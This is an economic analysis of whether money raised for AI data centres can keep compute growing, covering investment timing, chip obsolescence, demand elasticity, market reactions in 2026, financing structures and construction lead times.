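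Suppose a $1 trillion project has an even chance of returning $2.50 or $0.30 per dollar invested. Building it all at once has an expected profit of $400 billion. The company could instead invest $100 billion first, with an expected profit of $40 billion, and invest the other $900 billion only if the results are good. That happens half the time, and the second investment then earns a profit of $1.35 trillion. If the results take a year and the cost of capital is 15% a year, this plan is worth about $630 billion. Starting small is still better even if the results take four years.

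Better evidence can remove the reason to wait. If early signs raise the chance of success to 80%, building everything now is worth $1,060 billion, slightly more than the $1,045 billion from waiting a year. The company would then increase this year's spending tenfold. Investors who proceed in stages may ignore most good news but respond very strongly to news that settles their main doubt. A poll in which a lab's own staff estimate their productivity is unlikely to settle it, but several quarters of sales might.

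Investors might be able to judge returns before sales come in. Epoch AI suggests that future benchmarks could track economic value more closely, and that companies could get results sooner by building faster. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a company can apply for permits before it has the money to build. But benchmarks have been an unreliable guide to sales so far, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch AI also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, so each increase would take longer than the last.

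Actual spending looks more like a series of steps than a single jump. By the Wachters' count, the hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and company forecasts imply a 98% rise in 2026. The Wachters point out that standard adjustment-cost models predict the opposite, with the fastest growth right after the shock. Spending would accelerate this way if companies gained confidence from each year's results, but also if they wanted to expand faster from the start and had to wait for suppliers.

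### Faster obsolescence

Faster research may also shorten the time investors have to earn their money back. If chips lasted three years instead of four, each dollar of chips would have to earn about 48 cents a year, and desired capital would fall by 25%. If they lasted only two years, it would fall by 52%. Investors would have to raise their estimate of the chance of a boom from zero to 22% to offset the effect of going from four years to three.

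The effect on yearly spending is much smaller, because companies have to replace short-lived chips more often.

| Useful life of chips | Desired capital | Yearly spending to maintain it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 100 | 25 |
| 3 years | 75 | 25 |
| 2 years | 48 | 24 |

Capital expenditure could therefore stay high while the number of working chips fell. Total compute could still grow if chips had shorter lives because better ones replaced them, since each new chip would do more work, but not if chips simply wore out sooner.

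Better chip designs reduce the value of older chips, but better algorithms usually run on chips that a company already owns and make them more productive. AI has so far helped mostly with software, so research automation may for now extend the useful life of existing chips. The 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 is some evidence of this, since owners of older chips could hardly have charged more if new technology were making those chips worthless.

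Trained models are less protected against faster progress. If a lab sells each model for ten months before a better one replaces it, and progress then becomes 25% faster, it has only eight months to sell the next one. It must then earn 25% more per month to recover the same training cost. This risk already exists, as OpenAI's revenue stalled within about two months of its rivals pulling ahead. A lab can reduce the risk by using research gains to make training cheaper, but it will be tempted to spend the savings on a larger model.

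### Cheaper AI and the demand for compute

If researchers halve the compute needed for a task, customers need half as many chips to do the same work. Sceptics conclude that better algorithms could make planned data centres unnecessary. Others usually reply that cheaper AI attracts so much extra use that total demand for compute rises, which economists call a rebound effect.

The effect on total compute depends on the price elasticity of demand, here the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. If the price of a task falls in proportion to the compute it needs and the elasticity is 1, halving the compute per task doubles the number of tasks, so total compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, total compute falls by 29%, and with an elasticity of 2 it doubles.

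Wachter and Wachter treat AI output as interchangeable with everything else the economy produces, so the AI sector can sell any amount without lowering its price. This makes their model very favourable to investment. Adding an ordinary demand curve to their formula gives much smaller effects:

| Price elasticity of demand for AI | Effect of a 2.69-fold boom on desired capital |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −39% |
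| 1 | None |
| 2 | +49% |
| 3 | +76% |
| Unlimited, as in the original model | +169% |

A real gain in productivity could therefore reduce investment if customers did not want much more AI at lower prices. Recent experience suggests that they do. Menlo Ventures' figures for open models imply that use rose about elevenfold in a year while prices fell by two thirds. If lower prices had caused all of that growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 2.2. The true figure is lower because use would have grown even at the old price, but it may well be above 1.

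Demand may respond less once AI has taken over the tasks that suit it best. In EconoTimes' *AI investors differ on whether spending will pay off* (2026), one investor estimates that justifying $7 trillion of projected spending would take about $6 trillion of AI revenue, and doubts that AI will bring in that much by 2030. Another says that the cost of producing tokens is falling faster than their price, which widens margins and makes AI affordable to more people. Both could be right for a while. Wider margins encourage companies to build more data centres, but competition between these may later push prices down towards costs. Companies that had taken on long-term debt on the assumption of high prices would then struggle to repay it.

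### Rivalry

Competition can lead companies to invest more than the industry as a whole can earn back. If five companies each expect to win 30% of a market and build for that share, together they build for 150% of the market. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed that research races in which the winner takes nearly everything can attract too much total investment, even when entering makes sense for each company.

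To see how much of the AI boom could come from several companies each expecting to win, the Wachters repeated their calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. Under that assumption, Amazon's spending implies an expected 2-fold rise in its own productivity, Meta's 2.5-fold, Alphabet's 3.1-fold, Microsoft's 3.6-fold and Oracle's 6.1-fold. Each company would still have to expect a large gain from its own investment, so these overlapping expectations cannot account for all the spending. Amazon's figure is probably too low, because its spending in 2022 included warehouses and delivery.

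Rivalry also weakens the case for investing in stages. In the $1 trillion example, waiting a year was worth more than building everything at once. If the delay let a rival take 40% of the later profit, waiting would be worth about $390 billion and building at once $400 billion. Visible research automation could increase the pressure to build at once, because a company that believes its rival's research is accelerating may fear that it can never catch up. In its filing, Anthropic treats falling behind in automating AI research as a threat to its business.

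Investment can therefore rise without any increase in the returns investors expect for the industry. The motive for investing makes little difference to the growth of compute at first, because a data centre that loses money still has working chips, which someone else can buy cheaply if the owner goes bankrupt. But lenders who lose money on the first round will be less willing to fund the next, so rivalry is better at bringing spending forward than at keeping it growing for many years. Market power can also reduce investment, because a company with few competitors may build less to keep prices high.

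### Bond yields and shares around model releases

Financial markets offer a way to test whether news about AI progress changes expectations. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied the weeks around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They compared changes in US government bond yields (the interest rates investors earn on the bonds) with changes around randomly chosen dates in the same years.

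Long-term yields fell around the model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. With a window of 15 trading days on each side, randomly chosen dates would produce a pattern this strong only about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. With a window twice as long, the figure is 13%, which is too high to rule out chance.

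The releases could have been good or bad news about AI progress, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted them using forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the releases where the expected date moved closer. Leaving out up to three releases did not reverse this result, though leaving out some combinations made it statistically insignificant. This check matters because OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when yields could have fallen for other reasons.

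Yields fell, which is surprising because in standard theory, people who expect to be much richer save less today, and this raises interest rates. A greater risk of human extinction should also raise rates, since people would have less reason to save. Investors may have become less hopeful about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes. They may also have expected wealthy people to receive most of the gains from AI and put them into safe assets, or expected faster growth to improve the government's finances. The newsletter thetwocents calculates in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, and that yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully believed in that growth.

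Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, complicates all these explanations. Andrews and Farboodi report that it finds yields fall around the release of closed models but rise around the release of open ones. If investors cared only about how fast AI was improving, good open models should have had a similar effect to closed ones.

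The results for shares are more relevant to the investment argument. If releases that signalled faster progress had raised the returns investors expected from AI, Nvidia's share price should have risen around them, since most large labs use its chips. Neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, moved systematically. This is weak evidence against the third premise, because Nvidia's shares are so volatile that a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 30 dates. Investors may also have expected the improvements long before the releases. The sample ends in 2025, before the largest reported gains from research automation, and model releases reveal much besides how a lab does its research.

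Lower yields could encourage investment by making borrowing cheaper, but the effect would be tiny. In the Wachters' formula, lowering the required return from 15% to 14.9% increases desired capital by less than 0.4%. If model releases affect investment, they must do so mainly by changing expected profits.

### The market falls of November 2026

Share prices reacted much more visibly to news about revenue and construction in late 2026. The S&P 500 reached a record on October 6. On November 3, US voters backed candidates and local measures that would limit data centres. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the index fell by 4.4% on November 5. By November 11, it was back within 2.6% of its record, according to the Associated Press's *AI stocks lead Wall Street rebound* (2026).

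Investors had become more doubtful that companies could build what they planned, which is different from doubting that AI would be valuable. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who now expected growth in the industry's capital expenditure to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. Ives still thought spending would exceed $1 trillion in 2027. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports an estimate by UBS analysts that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk. If investors think local opposition will stop new data centres, even strong evidence of research automation may not change their plans.

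A second large fall came on November 20, when the S&P 500 lost 3.7% and an index of chip makers lost 10.7%. NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) attributes the fall to doubts about AI companies' high valuations and heavy spending, the election results, and a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Prices had partly recovered by December 1, when the S&P 500 was 5.3% below its record, but Nvidia was still down roughly 34%, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover more* (2026).

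On December 4, investors learned that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the fourth quarter. In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within the day. In New York, Nvidia fell about 8%, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). CEO Jensen Huang's troubles probably contributed to Nvidia's fall, but its competitors Broadcom and AMD fell about as much.

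These episodes suggest that shareholders respond strongly to sales and limits on building, and less to progress in the models. But the comparison is unfair because journalists look for causes after a large fall, while Andrews and Farboodi chose their dates without regard to price movements. A company may also keep to its plans when its shares fall, particularly if it can pay for them from its own profits.

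Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19 may help provide better evidence on a question Cunningham and colleagues wanted to answer: how a lab's cost of raising money changes when its models improve. Economists can now watch how a leading lab's shares respond to each release, though they will need many releases to separate that response from everything else that moves the price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They reached $115.10 on the first day and ended the second at $88.30 as the whole AI sector fell.

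## Whether enough capital can be raised

The fourth premise is that AI companies and their suppliers can fund the data centres they want to build. Until 2026, the largest builders could cover their spending with the cash their businesses earned, much of it from advertising, software and retail. Their planned spending now exceeds that cash, so further growth depends on lenders and outside investors.

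### Spending and commitments

Wachter and Wachter collected the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from company filings and forecasts. They compared it with US gross domestic product (GDP) and with all private spending on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Share of US GDP | Share of US private investment |
|---|---|---|---|
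| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% | 19.2% |

The percentages are approximate. They include spending abroad and on things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the table leaves out xAI and four specialist companies that rent out AI chips, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025.

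Spending plans for 2026 have grown since the Wachters made these estimates in June. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by late October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expected to spend $720–740 billion. With the $65 billion forecast for Oracle, the total is about $800 billion. Microsoft had just cut its figure by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late delivering capacity.

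The companies have not yet given figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them. The rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects more than $1.3 trillion from six companies, including SpaceX, according to Sina's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). The research firm TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion from nine US and Chinese companies, as Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports. That would be a rise of 60%, compared with 106% in 2026, although the increase in dollars would be slightly larger.

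Some of this spending is hard to cancel. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of future leases and other obligations, some of which run past 2031 (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The total is more than five times what Alphabet plans to invest in 2026. These contracts would keep Alphabet spending for a while even if expectations fell, but they also leave it less financial room to invest more if research automation produced good results.

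### The cost of the US build-out

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates how much money the United States would need for the data centres it is likely to build. He starts with a 200-megawatt site for training AI, which costs about $8.2 billion. Chips and other computing equipment account for $5.6 billion of this, the building for $2.2 billion and extra power infrastructure for $0.4 billion. A one-gigawatt site costs five times as much, or about $41 billion.

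Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. This would take about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of US GDP a year. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 183 gigawatts would cost about $7.5 trillion, so the other $2.8 trillion would be early spending on sites that open after 2032. The total depends on companies finding enough power and chips, and he warns that they may not.

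Even $10.3 trillion would not keep spending growing at its recent pace. If about $1.2 trillion of it is spent in 2025 and 2026, spending over the remaining six years would average about $1.5 trillion a year. Spending could therefore almost double from its 2026 level, then stay flat, and still reach the projected total. If it instead kept growing by 70% a year, the $10.3 trillion would run out in 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection is therefore compatible with a sharp slowdown in compute growth before then.

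### When spending passes cash flow

Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' capital expenditure to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. Operating cash flow is the cash a business takes in from customers minus its running costs, and free cash flow is what remains of it after capital expenditure.

Combined free cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. In the latest quarter, it was negative at all but Microsoft. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European Commission fine and chips it was building to sell. Its shares fell even though its cloud revenue had doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

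S&P expects free cash flow at its six companies to be negative in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company can fund its plan, and companies this profitable can borrow. Smaller builders have much less money of their own. International Business Times' *Companies Are Spending Billions To Build Data Centers* (2026) reports that CoreWeave and Applied Digital spent about $8.5 billion on property and equipment in their latest reported quarters but generated only $743 million in cash from operations.

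### Leases, joint ventures, project debt and private credit

Outside investors now pay for a large part of the build-out. In a draft from March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that the hyperscalers will need $2.9 trillion for additional computing from 2025 to 2028, more than half of it from outside investors. About 40% of the total would be debt.

A hyperscaler can lease a data centre from a property company or infrastructure fund, avoiding the upfront cost but committing to years of rent. The rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, $660 billion of which did not appear on their balance sheets. Investors who look only at reported debt may therefore underestimate what these companies owe. The data centre's owner often depends on a single tenant, which might well move its work into its own buildings if demand for AI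 fell.

A joint venture lets a company share ownership of a site with outside investors. Meta sold 80% of Hyperion, a two-gigawatt project, to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, 90% of the project's roughly $30 billion cost. By Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates, the building and power supply for two gigawatts would cost $26 billion, so the $30 billion probably excludes most of the chips.

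Meta will rent the whole site from 2029 under five successive four-year leases. It can leave after any of them, but if the site then sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. This guarantee gives lenders much of the security of a 20-year lease. Meta pays for the flexibility through the debt's 6.58% interest rate, which is at least one percentage point higher than it would have paid on its own bonds and adds more than $5 billion in interest. If AI demand collapsed, Meta might have to pay on the guarantee just when its other AI investments were losing money.

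Project debt is a loan that lenders expect to recover from one site's income. Lenders often provide 70% to 80% of the cost of the building and power supply, a far larger share than a hyperscaler normally borrows against all its assets. A late grid connection or chip delivery can leave the project owing interest before it collects any rent. The building may also become outdated before the owner repays the loan, since each generation of chips needs more power and cooling in the same space.

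Private credit consists of loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. Morgan Stanley expects it to supply about $800 billion, or 70% of the debt. These loans rarely trade, so outsiders find it hard to tell who would bear the losses if borrowers defaulted. Some lenders also package data-centre loans and sell them on, which gives them less reason to check each borrower carefully. A few companies have started borrowing against chips, much as airlines borrow against aircraft, but chips lose their value much faster.

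The higher price of outside money does not seem to be a serious obstacle. In the Wachters' formula, raising the required return by one percentage point, roughly the extra interest on Hyperion, reduces the capital that companies want by less than 4%. A larger danger is that investors will reach the limit of what they are willing to hold. Shares in data-centre property companies used to offer some protection when the stock market fell, because they moved only about half as much as the market, but by the end of 2025 they moved about as much as the market. A pension fund that already owns many technology shares therefore has less reason to add data centres.

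### How earlier booms ended

The projected build-out would be larger relative to the US economy than earlier investment booms.

| Boom | Period | Average share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Telecommunications | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |

Investment peaked well above these averages. Telecommunications investment reached about 1.5% of GDP, by Wachter and Wachter's figures, and AI investment passed that level in 2026. The investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), put AI data-centre spending in mid-2025 at around 20% of the railways' peak share of GDP. AI spending was 1.2% of GDP that year, which would put the railways' peak at about 6%, well above AI's highest level so far.

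The railway boom included several financial crises. In 1873, the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. Construction of new track fell by more than half within two years but later recovered, and the US network more than doubled between 1873 and 1890. After another panic in 1893, courts took over bankrupt railways that owned about a quarter of the country's track.

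During the telecommunications boom, companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre. The boom ended when traffic grew more slowly than they had assumed, and prices collapsed because too many companies had laid fibre. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and investment stayed low for years. Much of the unused fibre was later put to use as internet traffic grew.

In both cases, many investors lost their money while the public kept a useful network. AI data centres would hold their value less well during a long pause. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and most of the rest on buildings that can last for decades. After a five-year break in funding, the buildings and power connections would still be useful, but most of the chips would be close to worthless. The railways' recovery after 1873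 also does little to support the investment argument, because a few years of low spending around 2030 would be the slowdown that research automation is supposed to postpone.

### The limit set by GDP

Even with willing investors, AI spending cannot keep growing much faster than the economy. Cunningham and colleagues list capital and broader economic growth among the things that may limit compute. At recent growth rates, spending would soon reach that limit. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that US spending on AI compute grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025.

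The table below starts with AI capital expenditure at 1% of world output, about its level in 2026, and assumes world output grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

| Yearly growth in AI spending | Years to reach 5% of world output | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 140% | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

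The last column is only a mathematical limit, since people also need to consume some of what the world produces. The world invests about a quarter of its output, including in housing and roads, so AI spending at 10% of output would take two fifths of all investment. In the United States, AI's share of private investment is already rising fast. If AI spending kept growing at 44% a year, the rate the Wachters estimate for 2027, it would equal about half of US private investment by 2030.

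AI could raise the limit by making the economy grow faster, and *GATE* includes this effect. But faster growth would delay reaching the limit very little. If AI spending grew by 70% a year, it would reach a tenth of world output after 4.8 years with output growing by 5% a year, and after 5.3 years with output growing by 10%. AI spending's share of output would stay constant only if the whole economy also grew by 70% a year.

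Persuading investors to accept a larger share helps more, though still not much. Suppose they would normally stop at 3% of world output but raise that limit to 5% because of evidence of research automation. If spending grows 70% a year, the higher limit allows about one more year of growth. It allows about three more if spending grows only about 25% a year, but compute growth would already have slowed by then.

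### The $6 trillion revenue claim

Sceptics often cite an estimate that AI will need $6 trillion of revenue a year by 2031 to pay for its data centres. The figure comes from *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), part of the consultancy Bain & Company's yearly technology report. Bain expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031. *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bain assumes this spending will equal 25% of the industry's revenue, in line with trends among cloud providers. Dividing $1.5 trillion by 0.25 gives $6 trillion. *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026) describes the same calculation.

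Bain used the same ratio a year earlier. Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025) put the requirement at $2 trillion by 2030 and found that existing sources would fall $800 billion short. That requirement was based on yearly investment of about $500 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth*. The revenue requirement has since tripled because the spending forecast tripled.

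The ratio describes a typical healthy cloud business rather than the minimum investors need to get their money back. The earlier assumptions of a 15% return and a 25% yearly loss of value allow a rough check. If companies spent $1.5 trillion every year, they would eventually own $6 trillion of equipment and buildings, which would have to earn $2.4 trillion a year after running costs. The industry would need $4 trillion of yearly revenue if electricity, staff and other running costs took 40% of it, and the full $6 trillion if they took 60%. Bain's figure is therefore plausible but probably high, especially since buildings lose value more slowly than chips.

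Data centres could earn that much if customers used them fully. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that fully used AI data centres earn yearly revenue of the same order of magnitude as the investment in them. On that estimate, $6 trillion of data centres could bring in several trillion dollars a year. It is uncertain whether customers would buy that much at current prices.

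Bain expects existing products to bring in $1.2–1.8 trillion by 2031, of which businesses would pay $1–1.4 trillion. That is at least $4.2 trillion short of the $6 trillion needed. Self-driving vehicles, robots and simulations, and advertising in chatbots could add about $1.5 trillion. The remaining $2.7 trillion would have to come from products that don't exist yet. Earning $6 trillion would probably require the broad automation of ordinary jobs, since it is about 12% of what the world's workers earn. To reach it from the $177 billion that businesses now spend on AI, revenue would have to double every year until 2031. That is slower than its recent growth, but it would have to continue for much longer.

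Bain's spending forecast looks too low. Bain estimates that the five largest builders could spend $780 billion in 2026, so reaching $1.5 trillion in 2031 would take growth of only about 14% a year. TrendForce expects nine companies to pass $1.5 trillion as early as 2027. If they do, either spending will stay nearly flat through 2031 or the industry will need far more than $6 trillion by then. Bain's forecast thus already includes a sharp slowdown in spending growth, and sceptics who cite it are asking whether AI can pay for that slower build-out.

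### Which financiers respond to research gains

Shareholders have the most reason to respond to signs of research automation, because their gains have no upper limit, while a lender can earn no more than the agreed interest. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million, with $90 million from lenders and $10 million from its owner. If its value rises by 20%, the owner's stake triples and the lenders are still owed $90 million. If its value falls by 20%, the owner loses everything and the lenders lose $10 million. Lenders therefore care mainly about who will pay the rent and what they could sell the site for.

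Venture capital funds and buyers of Anthropic's shares are the investors most likely to act on a lab's evidence about its own research. Managers at the hyperscalers may also respond. Google, for example, has its own AI researchers and can judge from direct experience how much the tools help. Until recently, a manager who found the evidence convincing could spend more of the company's cash. Now that free cash flow is near zero, additional spending increasingly has to be funded by outside investors who lack that experience.

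Lenders usually want a signed contract with a highly rated company. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not have financed large data centres alone. They rely on the hyperscalers' good credit by renting capacity from them. Lenders to Hyperion need to believe that Meta will stay solvent for 20 years, but they do not need an opinion on whether AI speeds up research.

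Evidence of research automation can still influence lenders indirectly. A lab persuades a hyperscaler or chip supplier that its models will improve quickly, the larger company signs a lease or guarantees the lab's payments, and lenders then provide most of the money. Google and Broadcom provided this kind of support for Anthropic's data centres. When lenders supply 75% of a building's cost, each dollar from a convinced investor supports three dollars of debt, so a fairly small change of opinion among shareholders can have a large effect on the total raised.

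This works only while the hyperscalers' credit is strong enough to support more guarantees. Each guarantee adds to what they may owe, and rating agencies will eventually count it. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, says share prices are far ahead of debt-market pricing, which suggests that lenders were already less optimistic than shareholders in January. In July, Bazilian's *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (2026) still treated two questions as open: whether AI projects would generate enough cash and whether markets could absorb all the debt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply reduce their investment if it fails to produce revenue.

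Raising the $1.3–1.5 trillion that forecasters expect for 2027 looks feasible, since the largest builders are profitable and lenders still trust them to repay. Doubling that sum again would be much harder without a large rise in AI revenue. Customer contracts reassure lenders, but hyperscalers rely on a small number of AI labs as customers, and those labs need investors' money to pay their bills. If shareholders lost confidence in OpenAI or Anthropic, the labs might be unable to honour their contracts. The loans therefore depend partly on investors' expectations about research automation, even if the lenders never considered it.

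## How long money takes to become working compute

The fifth premise is that money raised for AI becomes working compute soon enough to affect a slowdown around 2030. Share prices can change in a day, and a large company can borrow billions within weeks, but a chip factory takes years to build.

### Epoch AI's table of lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a lab has to wait for more compute. Larger orders take longer because they depend on slower parts of the supply chain.

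| What the lab needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

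A factory upgrade takes two years mostly because the machines, many of them from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new factory first needs a building, which the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC expected to take about three years to construct in Arizona, not counting permits. The figure for power plants is optimistic, since the largest US plants have taken two to six years. Epoch AI chose the low end because it thinks strong demand from AI companies may remove some of the usual obstacles.

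From these figures, Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It applies this estimate to OpenAI, which probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

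Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, but the delay is five years rather than two. This is because the delays add up if a company waits to see what each expansion earns before it starts the next. Each 2.2-fold expansion adds about four months to the lead time, so the five expansions take about 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months longer than they would at the original lead time, or 60 months in total.

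If OpenAI instead ordered each expansion while still building the last one, the delay would be under two years. Epoch AI also acknowledges that lead times might grow only half as fast, in which case the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2033 even if OpenAI finished each expansion before ordering the next.

The table also links new chip factories to a single lab's spending, although factories supply the whole industry. The largest hyperscalers together already spend far more each year than the $300 billion in the last row. One lab can reach that figure by outbidding others for chips from existing factories. New factories become necessary when the industry's total demand for chips exceeds what existing ones can supply, so they matter more for the compute saturation point than for any one company's plans.

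### How fast companies have built since

Epoch AI tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits. Its *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for sites in the database.

The largest single data centre had the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months, or 3.3x a year. The record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months, or 2.3x a year. Computing power has grown faster because newer chips do more work per watt, improving by about 1.4x a year.

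These build times are shorter than the two to three years in the table, but they leave out part of the lead time. Epoch AI starts counting when land clearing or construction becomes visible. By then, the company has usually chosen the site and may have spent months arranging permits, power and finance.

Two data centres that SpaceX's AI business built fit the estimate well. Colossus 1 took 122 days. Colossus 2 had no computing capacity in February 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to have 11 times the original capacity of Colossus 1 by July 2026, 16 months later. Roughly ten times the compute would therefore take about a year longer. But this is only one pair of sites, and SpaceX is known for building unusually fast.

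SpaceX's next plan fits Epoch AI's estimate much less well. By that estimate, OpenAI's $15 billion of compute would grow to $300 billion only by late 2031 if the company waited for results at each step. SpaceX wants to spend at least $300 billion on capacity for 2027 alone. If it succeeds, the estimate will have been about four years too slow at this scale, although SpaceX also builds for customers such as Anthropic.

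The largest site's computing power may soon grow more slowly. As of June 2026, Epoch AI expected the largest site in January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with the computing power of 3.7 million H100s. Measured from Colossus 2 in July 2026, that would be a doubling every ten months instead of every seven. But the list includes only sites that Epoch AI has already found, and schedules can move earlier. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030.

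### How many projects are late

Companies announce far more capacity than they finish on time. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centres due to open that year, which would need 16 gigawatts in total. It expected 30% to 50% of them to be late, and some may never open (Hiar (2026), *Data center construction delays grow*). Only five gigawatts were under construction at the time (Axios (2026), *Global AI data center boom hits delays*). Since a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, most of the rest had little chance of opening in 2026.

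Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports a similar estimate from SynMax, which analyses satellite images. SynMax found that about 40% of US sites due in 2026 risked running more than three months late. The companies involved deny this.

SemiAnalysis, which sells its own data-centre forecasts, calls such claims misleading. Over six months, its forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for the space they rent changed by less than 5%.

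Both sides could be right, because many announced projects belong to developers who have not yet secured power or equipment, and a forecaster who never counted those projects has nothing to revise when they slip. Axios also reports that a record of nearly six gigawatts opened in 2025 and that 2026 was on track to beat it. The delays are a good reason to distrust announced totals, but a three-month delay matters little for a slowdown that may last years.

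### Grids, power equipment and memory

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, sees shortages at almost every stage. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of its 2026 report on AI, gives lead times of two to three years for transformers, five years for gas turbines and one to two years for high-end memory. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Natalie Kauf's IEA presentation, *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), adds grid connections, new transmission lines and advanced packaging, the step that joins an AI processor to its memory, to the list of shortages.

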